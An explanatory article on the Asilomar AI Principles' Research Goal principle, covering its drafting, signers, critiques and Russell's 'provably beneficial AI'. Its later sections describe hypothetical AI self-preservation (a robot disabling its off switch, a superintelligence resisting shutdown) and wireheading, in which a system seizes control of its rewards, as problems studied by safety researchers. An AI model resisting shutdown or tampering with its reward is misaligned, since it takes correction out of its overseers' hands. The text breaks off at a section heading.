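# The first Asilomar AI Principle: "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence"

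## What the principle says and where it came from

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements on how people should develop artificial intelligence (AI). They came out of Beneficial AI 2017, a conference that brought leading figures from universities and companies to Asilomar, on the California coast, in January 2017. The first is the Research Goal principle: "The goal of AI research should be to create not undirected intelligence ..."

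The principle is the first of five under "Research Issues" in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The other four cover funding, contact between scientists and policy-makers, a cooperative research culture, and races that could lead developers to cut corners on safety. Thirteen principles on "Ethics and Values" follow, then five on "Longer-term Issues", including one on the purposes of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks.

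The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the conference and publishes the list, is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers and benefits of powerful technologies. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre founded it in the spring of 2014 with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark. About thirty people from the Boston area came to its first meeting, at the Tegmarks' house. According to *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), they broadly agreed that the first big job was to make AI safety research respectable among mainstream scientists.

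In February 1975, biologists met at Asilomar and agreed on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. This earlier case of scientists setting rules for their own work is the usual explanation for holding the AI conference there, although the organisers' own account, the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), gives no reason.

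### Benefit, safety and alignment in one list

Beneficial AI is AI that does good for people, and the phrase also refers to the research and the movement that pursue it. AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing harm, from accidents to human extinction. AI alignment is work to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. The Future of Life Institute (2017) listed three unsolved problems in aligning a superintelligence: getting it to learn people's goals, adopt them, and keep them as it grows more capable. On the third problem, Tegmark worried in an interview in Davey's *Transcript* (2017) that machines might tire of helping people the way children tire of Lego.

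The 23 principles contain all three ideas. Under Principle 6, Safety, AI systems should be safe and secure for as long as they operate, and verifiably so where feasible. Under Principle 10, Value Alignment, designers of highly autonomous systems should be able to give assurance that the systems' goals and behaviour will fit human values throughout their operation. Both are requirements on a system, so an inspector could, at least in theory, check whether a particular system meets them.

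The Research Goal principle is about research, so nobody could inspect a system for compliance with it. It bears on what a laboratory chooses to study, what a funder pays for, and what a supervisor counts as progress. A team could build a car braking system that fully satisfies principle 6, on safety, without having any opinion about what its field is trying to achieve.

Principle 2, on funding, shows that the drafters meant "beneficial" to cover safety and alignment as well as economics and law. It calls for research on ensuring AI's beneficial use and gives sample questions: how to keep systems from malfunctioning or getting hacked, how to automate work while people keep their incomes and sense of purpose, how to update the law, and which values AI should align with.

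Ariel Conn of FLI wrote in *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that all the other principles derive from the first. As logic this is too strong, since nobody could deduce a right to control one's personal data from a sentence about research aims. Her point about responsibility holds up better. She thought AI research was still too tolerant of developers who disclaim responsibility for how their products are used. She cited Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, who observed that no civil engineer could get away with designing a bridge and leaving others to worry about whether it stays up. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that neutrality was not acceptable either, because if the uses of AI are always somebody else's problem, the people who already have power will gain more of it.

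### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The complaint about neutrality was two years old by the time of Asilomar. By Tegmark's account, many AI researchers with worries about the long term kept quiet in 2014 for fear of looking like alarmist technophobes. FLI planned its first conference with that fear in mind. The organisers kept the press out, let people attend at Tallinn's expense, and chose the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges".

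The meeting ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan. Russell sat on the organising committee, as did the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on the economy, law and ethics, how and when human-level AI might arrive, and whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was science or fiction. In a poll of the AI researchers present, the median guess for human-level AI was 2055. Within two weeks of the meeting, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) announced a $10 million gift from Elon Musk for research on "safe and beneficial" AI, most of it for technical work.

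An open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), set out what the participants agreed on. Its signatories recommended more research aimed at making increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed it, and the total later passed 8,000. Early signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned for years that superintelligence could destroy humanity. The letter was general enough for both to sign, though they agree on very little about AI risk.

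The specifics are in a companion paper with the same title. There Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gave each adjective its own job. "Beneficial" meant good for society. "Robust" meant that the benefits are guaranteed, because the systems do what people want them to do. (FLI later lowered the bar a little: the call for grant proposals that Conn announced in December 2017 asked for benefits that are "somewhat guaranteed".)

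Much of the paper is not about building AI. Its near-term priorities include forecasts of which jobs will disappear and when, economic measures better than GDP per head, liability rules for self-driving cars, the legality of autonomous weapons, and privacy. Computer science research comes next, divided into four areas. The long-term priorities cover the same four areas, with harder problems.

| Area | What researchers try to do | Near-term problem | Long-term problem |
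|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Prove that a system has certain formal properties | Self-driving cars in surroundings their designers only partly know | Systems that modify themselves, perhaps many times over |
| Validity | Make sure a system that meets its formal requirements has no unwanted effects | Badly chosen objectives | Values too broad for anyone to write down in full |
| Security | Stop outsiders from manipulating a system | Cyberattacks | "Containers" for AI whose behaviour nobody trusts yet |
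| Control | Keep meaningful human control once a system is running | Handovers between driver and automated car | Systems that would otherwise resist shutdown |

The word "beneficial" causes problems for validity. A proof about an AI system shows that if the environment meets assumptions φ, the system's behaviour meets requirements ψ. The proof can be correct and the system still harmful, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong thing to ask for. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container onto the floor so that it can clean up the same dirt again. Its designers should have asked for a clean floor. Russell and colleagues pointed out that no theorem could have established this, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" against which to check ψ. The first Asilomar principle uses the same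 word without defining it, and people have since disputed both "undirected" and "beneficial".

In 2015 people around FLI still treated benefit as an addition to capability. The letter's signatories wanted research not only on making AI more capable but also on maximising its benefit to society. They described this as an expansion of a field that had so far worked mostly on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) likewise asked for systems "not only capable, but also robust and beneficial". The 2017 principle drops the "only" and the "also". Read literally, it replaces researchers' existing aim instead of adding a second one.

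### Russell's proposal to change the field's goal

Russell had been arguing for an exchange of that kind since 2014, prompted by an essay on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate one another. In the essay, *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argued that talk of machines taking over had become a kind of religion and a distraction. He wrote that if cheap drones start killing people, the problem is the drones, and it hardly matters whether teenagers or an algorithm direct them.

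Russell replied that a machine is worrying if it is very good at making decisions in pursuit of a badly specified objective, even if it has no consciousness or malice. In his mathematical version, a system optimises over *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the "optimal" result may be terrible. If a delivery network's only objective is speed, for instance, nothing in that objective keeps noise or road deaths near normal levels. Lanier's point about drones still stands, because they need controlling whoever directs them. But Russell's argument shows why controlling the hardware may not be enough, since a capable system connected to the internet can act through equipment that nobody thought of as a weapon.

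Russell went on to say that the mainstream goal of AI research had always been to make better decisions, whatever the objective. He did not want governments to regulate basic research. According to the summary by Cambridge's CSER, *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, he instead wanted to change the field's goals from building pure intelligence to building intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He compared this with nuclear fusion, where containing the reaction is treated as part of the research rather than as a separate ethical concern.

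Russell developed the argument in his answer to the 2015 annual question on Edge. AI researchers start from a utility function *U*, a numerical score for how good each outcome is, and look for the action *a* that maximises its expected value, E[*U* | *a*]. They work hard on the maximising but take *U* as given. Russell therefore wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". A machine that converts all the matter it can reach into paper clips may be maximising its utility function very well. When such a system does something stupid, engineers tend to blame the utility function rather than the AI. Russell saw no reason to accept this excuse for a machine when he would not accept it from a person.

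As a remedy, Russell suggested having machines infer *U* by watching people, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning would learn that coffee is worth having in those circumstances, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell admitted that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, that their values vary from place to place, and that small errors in alignment might do more damage as machines improve. He was still hopeful, partly because humanity has left a large record of what people do and how they feel about it, and partly because companies cannot sell domestic robots that misread their owners.

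### Where "undirected" comes from

Russell's sentence contrasts "pure intelligence" with aligned intelligence, just as the Asilomar principle contrasts undirected intelligence with beneficial intelligence. Russell also used the word "beneficial". His undated slides on FLI's website propose "provably beneficial AI", followed by "Yes, but how?" However, neither of his Edge pieces contains the word "undirected".

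The word "undirected" does not appear in the 2015 open letter, although Tegmark's *Life 3.0* summarizes the letter as redefining AI's goal and states the new goal in exactly the words of the Research Goal principle. The closest passage in the letter is its remark about techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose, and the "not only capable" wording Tegmark used in January 2015 is milder. *Life 3.0* came out in August 2017, seven months after the conference, so he may have been describing the letter in the principle's language.

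Tallinn compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. He said the challenge at first is acceleration, but once the rocket picks up speed, somebody has to think about steering. On that comparison, an undirected intelligence would be a rocket with nobody steering. The similarity to the principle is suggestive, but nothing connects his remark to the drafting.

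The earliest traceable use of the phrase is therefore the list of January 2017, and who wrote the phrase is unknown. Tegmark is a reasonable guess, given his role at FLI and his fondness for the sentence. Russell is another, since his own version was close. The phrase may also have no single author, since FLI's team assembled the first draft from other people's reports and the attendees then reworked it.

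## How the principle was drafted and who signed it

By the Future of Life Institute's own account, its team began before the Asilomar conference by reading reports on the opportunities and threats of AI. They compiled a long list of the views in these reports on how to manage the technology, then shortened it by looking for overlaps. Next they surveyed the people due to attend, asking for improvements and additional principles, and took a heavily revised list to the conference.

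Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended, saw this as a kind of meta-analysis. Stanford University, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House had recently put out their own proposals. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Lin told Conn that the field now needed someone to consolidate them, and that he signed the principles because FLI had done so.

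### The conference

FLI held a workshop for recipients of its research grants from 3 to 5 January 2017, followed by a conference that opened with a reception on the evening of 5 January and ended at lunchtime on 8 January. Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists the scientific organising committee as Tegmark, Russell, the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google, Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padua, and Bart Selman of Cornell. The sponsors were Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines. Musk and Tallinn also spoke at the conference and signed the principles.

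The programme had five main sessions:

| Session | Subject | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Friday morning | Progress since Puerto Rico in AI, economics and law | Brynjolfsson, Russell, Yoshua Bengio (Montreal) |
| Friday afternoon | Automation, income and purpose | Andrew Ng (Baidu), Eric Schmidt (Google), Jeffrey Sachs (Columbia) |
| Saturday morning | Whether, when and how human-level AI will arrive | Demis Hassabis (DeepMind), Ray Kurzweil (Google), Yann LeCun (Facebook) |
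| Saturday afternoon | Superintelligence | Nick Bostrom (Oxford), Musk, Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI) |
| Sunday morning | Law, policy and ethics | Anthony Romero (American Civil Liberties Union), Kate Crawford (Microsoft and MIT), Sam Altman (OpenAI) |

Small groups discussed the draft principles between the talks. They proposed several new principles, reworded others, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle.

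A blogger with no technical background described the drafting discussions in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). He thought most of the drafts were "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch brilliant people debate them. At his own table, a Harvard professor explained the moral reasoning behind each suggestion and led everyone to an answer that seemed obvious in hindsight. Friends at other tables told him that some people rolled their eyes while others became very emotional, and his girlfriend said that people at some tables nearly came to blows. Much of this account is second-hand and meant to be funny, but Gizmodo also reported that the discussions were often contentious.

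The blogger did not say who argued for what, because the conference discouraged such reports. FLI called the arrangement a "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement), and posted talks only with the speaker's approval. It has not published the draft lists, the rejected wordings or the vote on any principle. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Research Goal principle had a rival version, whether it was on FLI's first list or came out of a discussion group, or how close the vote was.

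Lin told Gizmodo that the group was trying to set standards for "a field that has no cohesive identity". He told Conn that lawyers and architects need specified training and a licence, but anyone who can write code is effectively a programmer. No professional body could have adopted the principles on behalf of everyone who builds AI, and FLI instead polled the people it had invited.

### What the 90% rule shows

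In the last step, FLI surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle. A principle made the final list only if at least 90% of attendees supported it, and 23 principles met that threshold.

About 160 people probably attended the conference. Conn's page lists 141 people in the group photograph, one of them unidentified, and 16 more who missed it, but leaves out at least two speakers, Hassabis and the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati. If everyone who attended answered the survey, as few as 17 people could keep a principle off the list.

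The rule applied to each principle separately, so it did not require anyone to endorse all 23. Suppose that every principle got exactly 90%, and that a person's view of one principle says nothing about their view of the others. The share of attendees who accept the whole list is then 0.9 multiplied by itself 23 times:

0.9²³ ≈ 0.09

That is about 9%, or 14 people out of 160. The figure is only an illustration, and both assumptions are probably wrong. Some principles must have had more than 90% support, and with 97% support for each, about half the attendees would accept the full list. Objections also tend to cluster, since someone who regards superintelligence as science fiction may dislike several of the longer-term principles. With 90% support for each principle, the share accepting the full list could range from 90%, if the same tenth of the attendees rejected every principle, to zero,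 if ten of the principles were each rejected by a different tenth.

Since each principle had at least 90% support, the average attendee must have supported at least 20.7 of the 23, however the objections were distributed. So the attendees agreed on a great deal, though possibly few of them accepted the whole list.

The rule probably affected the wording too. When 17 people can block a sentence, a vague version is more likely to pass than a precise one because it gives them less to object to. This may partly explain why the Research Goal principle does not define "beneficial". The 90% is a share of the people FLI invited, so it is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. FLI had described the purpose of the conference as finding out the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist".

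### Signatures and signers

FLI then published the list and invited others to sign. CSER counted more than 1,500 signatures by 31 January 2017. Chidambaram's *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a proposal for a United Nations regulator, gives a breakdown of the signatures from the first year. The latest breakdown is in the text of a California resolution from June 2023, reproduced in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023).

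| Date | AI and robotics researchers | Others | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 880 | about 1,400 | nearly 2,300 | Gizmodo |
| December 2017 | 892 | 1,445 | 2,337 | Chidambaram |
| June 2023 | 1,797 | 3,923 | 5,720 | CalMatters |
| 2026 | 1,797 | 3,923 | 5,720 | Future of Life Institute (total only) |

Chidambaram's figures are so close to Gizmodo's that he probably collected them well before December. Researchers made up 38% of the signers in his count and 31% in 2023. The total has not changed since June 2023, although FLI's page still has a form for new signatures, so either nobody new has signed or FLI has stopped updating the count. The page also shows an older count of 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others, which people sometimes copy by mistake. By comparison, FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems has 31,810 signatures.

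The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) named eleven signers: Hassabis, Bengio, Musk, Kurzweil, Russell, Romero, the physicist Stephen Hawking, Jeff Dean of Google, Tom Gruber of Apple, the technologist Tasha McCauley and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. It added that research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed the principles. These were individual endorsements and did not bind the signers' employers.

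Hawking and Dean signed, but neither is on FLI's attendance list. LeCun, Altman, Amodei and Crawford attended the Asilomar meeting but are not among the eleven named signers, and attending does not show that they signed.

Signing committed nobody to anything specific. FLI asks people to sign to show support. The *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) described the principles as "aspirational goals" and as material for discussion. Gizmodo pointed out that nobody had arranged to enforce or update them, and that a developer who ignored them would face no consequences. A researcher could sign the Research Goal principle and continue the same project unchanged.

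Some people signed despite doubts about particular principles. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with principle 19, which warns against assuming upper limits on what AI will be able to do. But it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was imminent, and he was much more worried about job losses. Lin signed although he found the meaning of "beneficial" in principle 1 unclear. A signature is therefore evidence that someone liked the list in general, but not of what they thought of any particular principle.

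Lin argued that norms can work without penalties. He said the United States followed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines for fear of condemnation, even though it had not signed it. But a landmine ban is specific, and other governments can see when somebody breaks it. It would be much harder to catch a laboratory creating "undirected intelligence".

### California's two resolutions

The California Legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. Assemblyman Kevin Kiley introduced the measure, Assembly Concurrent Resolution (ACR) 215, on 5 April. It passed the Assembly on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018). Nobody in either house voted against it.

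The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. It is a concurrent resolution, which states the opinion of the two houses. Such a resolution is not a statute, does not go to the governor, and gives companies and agencies no new duties. FLI's headline that the "State of California" had endorsed the principles therefore slightly overstated the endorsement.

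Five years later another Assembly member, Hoover, tried to repeat the endorsement with a nearly identical resolution, ACR 96. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August 2023, and on 23 August the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee, where it died. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy, wrongly lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, the day the legislative session expired, which may explain the mistake. CalMatters lists it as failed, and the actions in Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) end with the referral. The failure had no practical effect, since the 2018 resolution stands and a second one would have had no more legal force.

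The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the staff analysis for the Assembly hearing, suggests that the vote carried little political risk. No organisation had registered support or opposition. The analysis also lists four bills from that year that would have had practical effects, such as an inventory of high-risk automated systems in state agencies, and two of them had already stalled in appropriations committees. It describes the principles as putting people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, although none of the 23 mentions profits. Legislators could evidently read their own concerns into the list, much as the signers could.

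### Objections to the process

In *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), the Canadian scholars Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan argue that the wrong people wrote the principles. They say FLI repeated the main fault of the 1975 DNA meeting, where experts defined the problem before the public had any say. They accuse FLI of shutting the public out, strengthening industry's control over the rules for AI, and using the conference to promote longtermism, the view that people today should give priority to protecting humanity's distant future.

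Some of their facts are wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000, more than six times the number on FLI's list, possibly because they confused attendees with signers. They also name Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, among the people who were conspicuously absent, but the caption to the group photograph lists her in the seated row. Crawford, another critic, spoke on Sunday. The other absentees they name, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, are missing from the list.

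The charge about the agenda is partly right. Blue and Hogan write that the conference focused on existential risks and doomsday speculation, yet only one of the five sessions was about superintelligence, and two dealt largely with jobs, incomes and law. They also see an interest in getting around regulation, which doesn't fit well with a Sunday session on how to update laws and treaties. But the blogger at Slate Star Codex, who was sympathetic to FLI and admired the conference's result, thought the everyday topics gave prestigious researchers a respectable reason to come and hear about superintelligence. He thought the conference created a general belief that everyone valued alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". This is close to what Blue and Hogan mean by agenda-setting.

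Their case on industry is stronger. Google, DeepMind, Facebook, Apple, IBM, Microsoft, Baidu and OpenAI all had people on the stage, and two of the funders had invested in AI. Blue and Hogan quote Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the 1975 meeting. He thought such meetings work when publicly funded scientists hold them early, and warned that it is too late once company scientists dominate a field. Participants at a reunion at Asilomar in 2000 had already concluded that the original model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had grown too strong.

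Public participation was a weakness of the Future of Life Institute's process. Outsiders could comment on its moderated web page, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, but only once the list was final. According to Slate Star Codex, the attendees were also mostly American and European, and they realised during talks about arms races that they had few contacts among Chinese or Russian AI researchers.

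Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Gizmodo that the organisers wanted a very diverse set of people but also wanted to "ground the process in the expert knowledge of the AI developers", who understand what the systems can do and how they may develop. This is a good reason to consult developers about principle 6, for example, since they know best whether anyone can verify that a system is safe. It is a weaker reason to consult them about principle 1, because developers have no more authority than anyone else the research will affect to say what AI research is for and who should benefit from it.

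## What "undirected" and "beneficial" mean

The Research Goal principle rules out "undirected" intelligence as a goal but does not define the term. It could describe research that pursues capability with no purpose, a system that has no set goal, or a system outside human control. One of these faults can occur without the others. For example, a laboratory that pursued capability with no purpose could still build a chess program that has a definite goal and that anyone could switch off.

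### Three readings of "undirected"

Grammatically, "undirected" describes the intelligence, not the research. But Conn's December 2017 article on the principle for FLI is mostly about researchers. She compared them with the scientists in *Jurassic Park*, who were too busy finding out whether they could make dinosaurs to ask whether they should. She thought that until recently AI researchers had a good excuse, because their programs barely worked and were too limited to threaten anyone. Her article shows no concern about machines that lack goals, which supports reading "undirected" as a description of research with no purpose in view.

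Susan Craw, an AI researcher at Robert Gordon University, agreed with the principle but told Conn that "undirected" made the wording a little strange. She would have preferred to speak of beneficial research, which she thought was better defined. Her wording applies "beneficial" to what researchers are doing, which is also the emphasis of Conn's article.

Few researchers may ever have been undirected in this sense. Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute signed FLI's 2015 open letter and explained why in *Artificial intelligence* (Sandberg 2015). He agreed that the field had traditionally concentrated on making AI more capable, but he thought most of the motivation had been to make systems that do something useful. If so, the researchers had a purpose, and their mistake was to assume that a more capable system would serve it better. Russell and colleagues, who complained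 about work "neutral with respect to purpose", were likewise criticizing techniques rather than saying that researchers lacked a purpose.

The idea of a machine without a goal came up at Asilomar. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, the slides for his talk there, Russell (2017) listed common reasons for ignoring the risks of AI. One was that designers could simply leave out explicit goals, and he replied, "We need to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel". A listener could easily have taken "undirected" to mean having no goal, though nothing shows that the drafters understood it that way.

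The remaining reading of "undirected", as outside human control, appears in a bilingual copy of the Future of Life Institute's list on the website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's computer science department. The Chinese text contrasts intelligence that is 有益(于人类), "beneficial (to humanity)", with intelligence that is 不受(人类)控制, "not under (human) control". The translator added the bracketed references to humanity. The same word for control appears in principle 16, Human Control, under which people choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, so the two principles overlap in Chinese in a way that they do not in English.

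The document names no translator, and the translation is unreliable in places. The Chinese version of Principle 19, on upper limits to AI's abilities, warns against setting those limits too high, which is nearly the reverse of the English. So the translation is evidence of how some Chinese readers first encountered the Research Goal principle, but it is a poor guide to what the drafters meant.

### Are the two words opposites?

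Blue and Hogan also take "undirected" to mean uncontrolled. They call the link between the principle's two adjectives weak, because something uncontrolled can do good and something controlled can do harm. Richard Stevens, a lawyer at the Discovery Institute, had already complained in *Asilomar AI Principles: Ethics to Guide a Top-Down Control Regime* (2021) that "undirected" is undefined and is not the opposite of "beneficial". He suspected that the principle's wording leads readers to assume that directed intelligence must be beneficial, without asking who directs it.

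| | Does good | Does harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Under human control** | A surgical robot that a surgeon operates | An AI weapon that kills the dissidents a regime picks out |
| **Outside human control** | A spam filter that still works years after anyone last checked on it | A superintelligence that turns the Solar System into a computer for playing Go |

The weapon example comes from Rehbein (2018), a German critic of the principles, in *Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, and the Go player comes from Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*. If "undirected" means uncontrolled, the table supports Blue and Hogan, since every box has something in it. But the spam filter is a weak example, because somebody could switch it off even though nobody is supervising it. It is much harder to find a convincing example of a very powerful system that did good even though nobody could stop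 it. One might exist some day, but people want control over such systems because they cannot tell in advance whether the one they have built will do good.

The objection also assumes that a "not this, but that" sentence has to contrast opposites. A head teacher might say that the school's aim is not busy pupils but educated ones. This makes sense even though many busy pupils are educated, because the head teacher is telling the staff which of the two to aim for.

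If "undirected" means having no set goal, the objection is much more damaging. Tegmark's Go player has a single, definite goal, so it counts as directed. He argued that almost any goal gives a superintelligence a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Even one built only to minimise harm to humanity would defend itself, because people would do each other more harm in its absence. A pocket calculator, by contrast, has no goal and is useful. On this reading, the principle would count against the calculator but not the Go player, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone intended this reading.

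The word may instead refer to research with no purpose in view, as Conn's article suggests. The two adjectives are still not opposites on this reading. Research without a purpose often does good, as when number theory, which once had no practical use, became the basis of much of the encryption on the internet. Weapons research has a clear purpose but isn't beneficial. This hardly matters, though, because the principle is advice about what to aim for. Aiming for benefit can be good advice even if aimless research sometimes turns out well, and the word "beneficial" already excludes weapons research. It also excludes everything that "undirected" is meant to exclude. "Undirected" only names the mistake that FLI thought AI researchers were most likely to make, so the principle's meaning depends almost entirely on "beneficial".

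### Beneficial to whom?

The experts Conn interviewed liked the principle but disagreed about the word "beneficial". Lin told Conn that it means different things to different people, and that some group usually loses. Anyone who accepts that loss to maximise the total benefit is relying on consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. Lin thought engineers tended to reason this way without noticing, and so without knowing where the approach fails. For example, it might permit torturing a few people if that made everyone else happy enough, whereas a theory of rights would forbid it.

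John Havens, who ran an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at IEEE, told Conn that he loved the word "beneficial". In his experience, people tend to assume that anything intelligent or autonomous is good because it advances technology. Adding "beneficial" means people have to ask what it means, who benefits and what takes priority. He and Lin agree that the word needs a definition, but Havens was more confident that people would supply one.

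One critic, Rehbein, a professor of digital humanities at the University of Passau, asked who decides what counts as useful, and for whom. An autonomous weapon is useful to the company that sells it and the regime that buys it, but not to its victims. He also pointed out that FLI's 90% rule allowed a small minority to block a ban on such weapons. He wanted to reverse the burden of proof and permit them only if 90% of people were in favour.

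Rehbein also co-wrote a longer critique with seven others for the Federation of German Scientists. In that critique, *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) added that AI affects everyone, including people who never use a particular product. They wanted the principles' many undefined terms defined, and asked who has the right to define them. They started from the philosopher Hans Jonas's view that people should look first at the harm a decision might do in the future. People can probably agree more easily on disasters to avoid than on benefits to seek. But Bartosch and colleagues conceded that this method only establishes how people do not want to live, so somebody still has to propose a future that people do want.

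Joshua Greene gave a reason for agreeing early, even on something general. In *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017), he called the Research Goal principle a "bookend" to principle 23, under which superintelligence should benefit all humanity. Besides his view that toolmakers may not be neutral, he drew on the "veil of ignorance" of John Rawls and John Harsanyi, the idea that a fair outcome is one people would choose without knowing who they were going to be. In 2017 nobody knew which company or country would get the most powerful AI first, so most people could comfortably say that it should serve the common good, though whoever gets it may feel differently.

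Greene said the challenge was to make principles general enough for people to agree on without making them empty. The problem with keeping "beneficial" general is that a company can endorse the word before gaining any power and define it afterwards.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, saw the main difficulty as building a beneficial system at all. He told Conn that there are infinitely many possible intelligent agents with infinitely many possible goals, and that human goals are "a very narrow target in a vast sea". Most of the possible agents would be hostile to people or, just as dangerously, indifferent to them. Designers who aim only for capability will therefore probably miss the target. This is a good reason to aim for beneficial goals, but it does not establish how likely designers who do so are to fail, because that also depends on how well engineers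 can give a system the goals they intend.

### Russell's "provably beneficial" AI

Russell made the main technical attempt to define "beneficial" precisely. By his definition, which appears in BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, a machine is beneficial to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve people's objectives. The standard definition of an intelligent machine is almost the same, but refers to the machine's own objectives. The difficulty is that people's objectives are in people, not in machines.

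His Asilomar slides therefore describe a robot that works on three assumptions:

1. Its only objective is to realise human values as fully as possible.
2. At first it is uncertain what those values are.
3. The best source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell later replaced "values" with "preferences", the more common term in this research. A preference in this sense covers anything a person cares about, noble or not.

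Learning people's preferences from their behaviour is hard because a single action can have many explanations. Tegmark imagined an AI watching a firefighter run into a burning building and carry out a baby. The AI might conclude that she values the child's life above her own safety, or that she was cold or wanted the exercise. The hope is that a machine that sees many people make many decisions will gradually rule out the implausible explanations.

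"Provably" refers to a theorem that Russell wanted but did not yet have. Researchers would define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, and prove that the human is better off with the robot than without it. They would start with an idealised problem and gradually make it more realistic. Russell also hoped that AI researchers would define their field differently. He observed that a civil engineer says "I design bridges", not "I design bridges that don't fall ...". If AI researchers thought the same way, the Research Goal principle would not need the word "beneficial".

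### The off-switch game

The best-known result of this programme concerns shutdown. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch because, in Russell's phrase, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models a robot that is unsure of its objective. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

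Suppose the robot calculates that an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. The human knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human's decision | +10 | 0 | 6 |

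Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the human prevents an expected loss of 4 (0.4 × 10). So a robot that cares only about the human's interests will leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Likewise, in decision theory, free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

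The result depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. If lightning struck the switch half the time, regardless of what the robot was planning, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the robot would do better to act. Earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues had treated shutdown more like the lightning strike. At best, they could make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

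Russell used the same idea against "wireheading", in which a system that learns from rewards takes control of whatever produces them. He proposed that the system treat a reward as a human action that carries information about what people want. Taking control of the reward would then be pointless, because the system would lose that information.

On his slides, Russell wrote that designers solve the off-switch problem by not giving the robot an objective. Strictly speaking, the robot does have an objective, which is to satisfy human preferences, but it does not know what they are. Such a beneficial machine has no fixed goal in the ordinary sense, which is another reason not to read "undirected" as "goalless".

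### When the robot stops deferring

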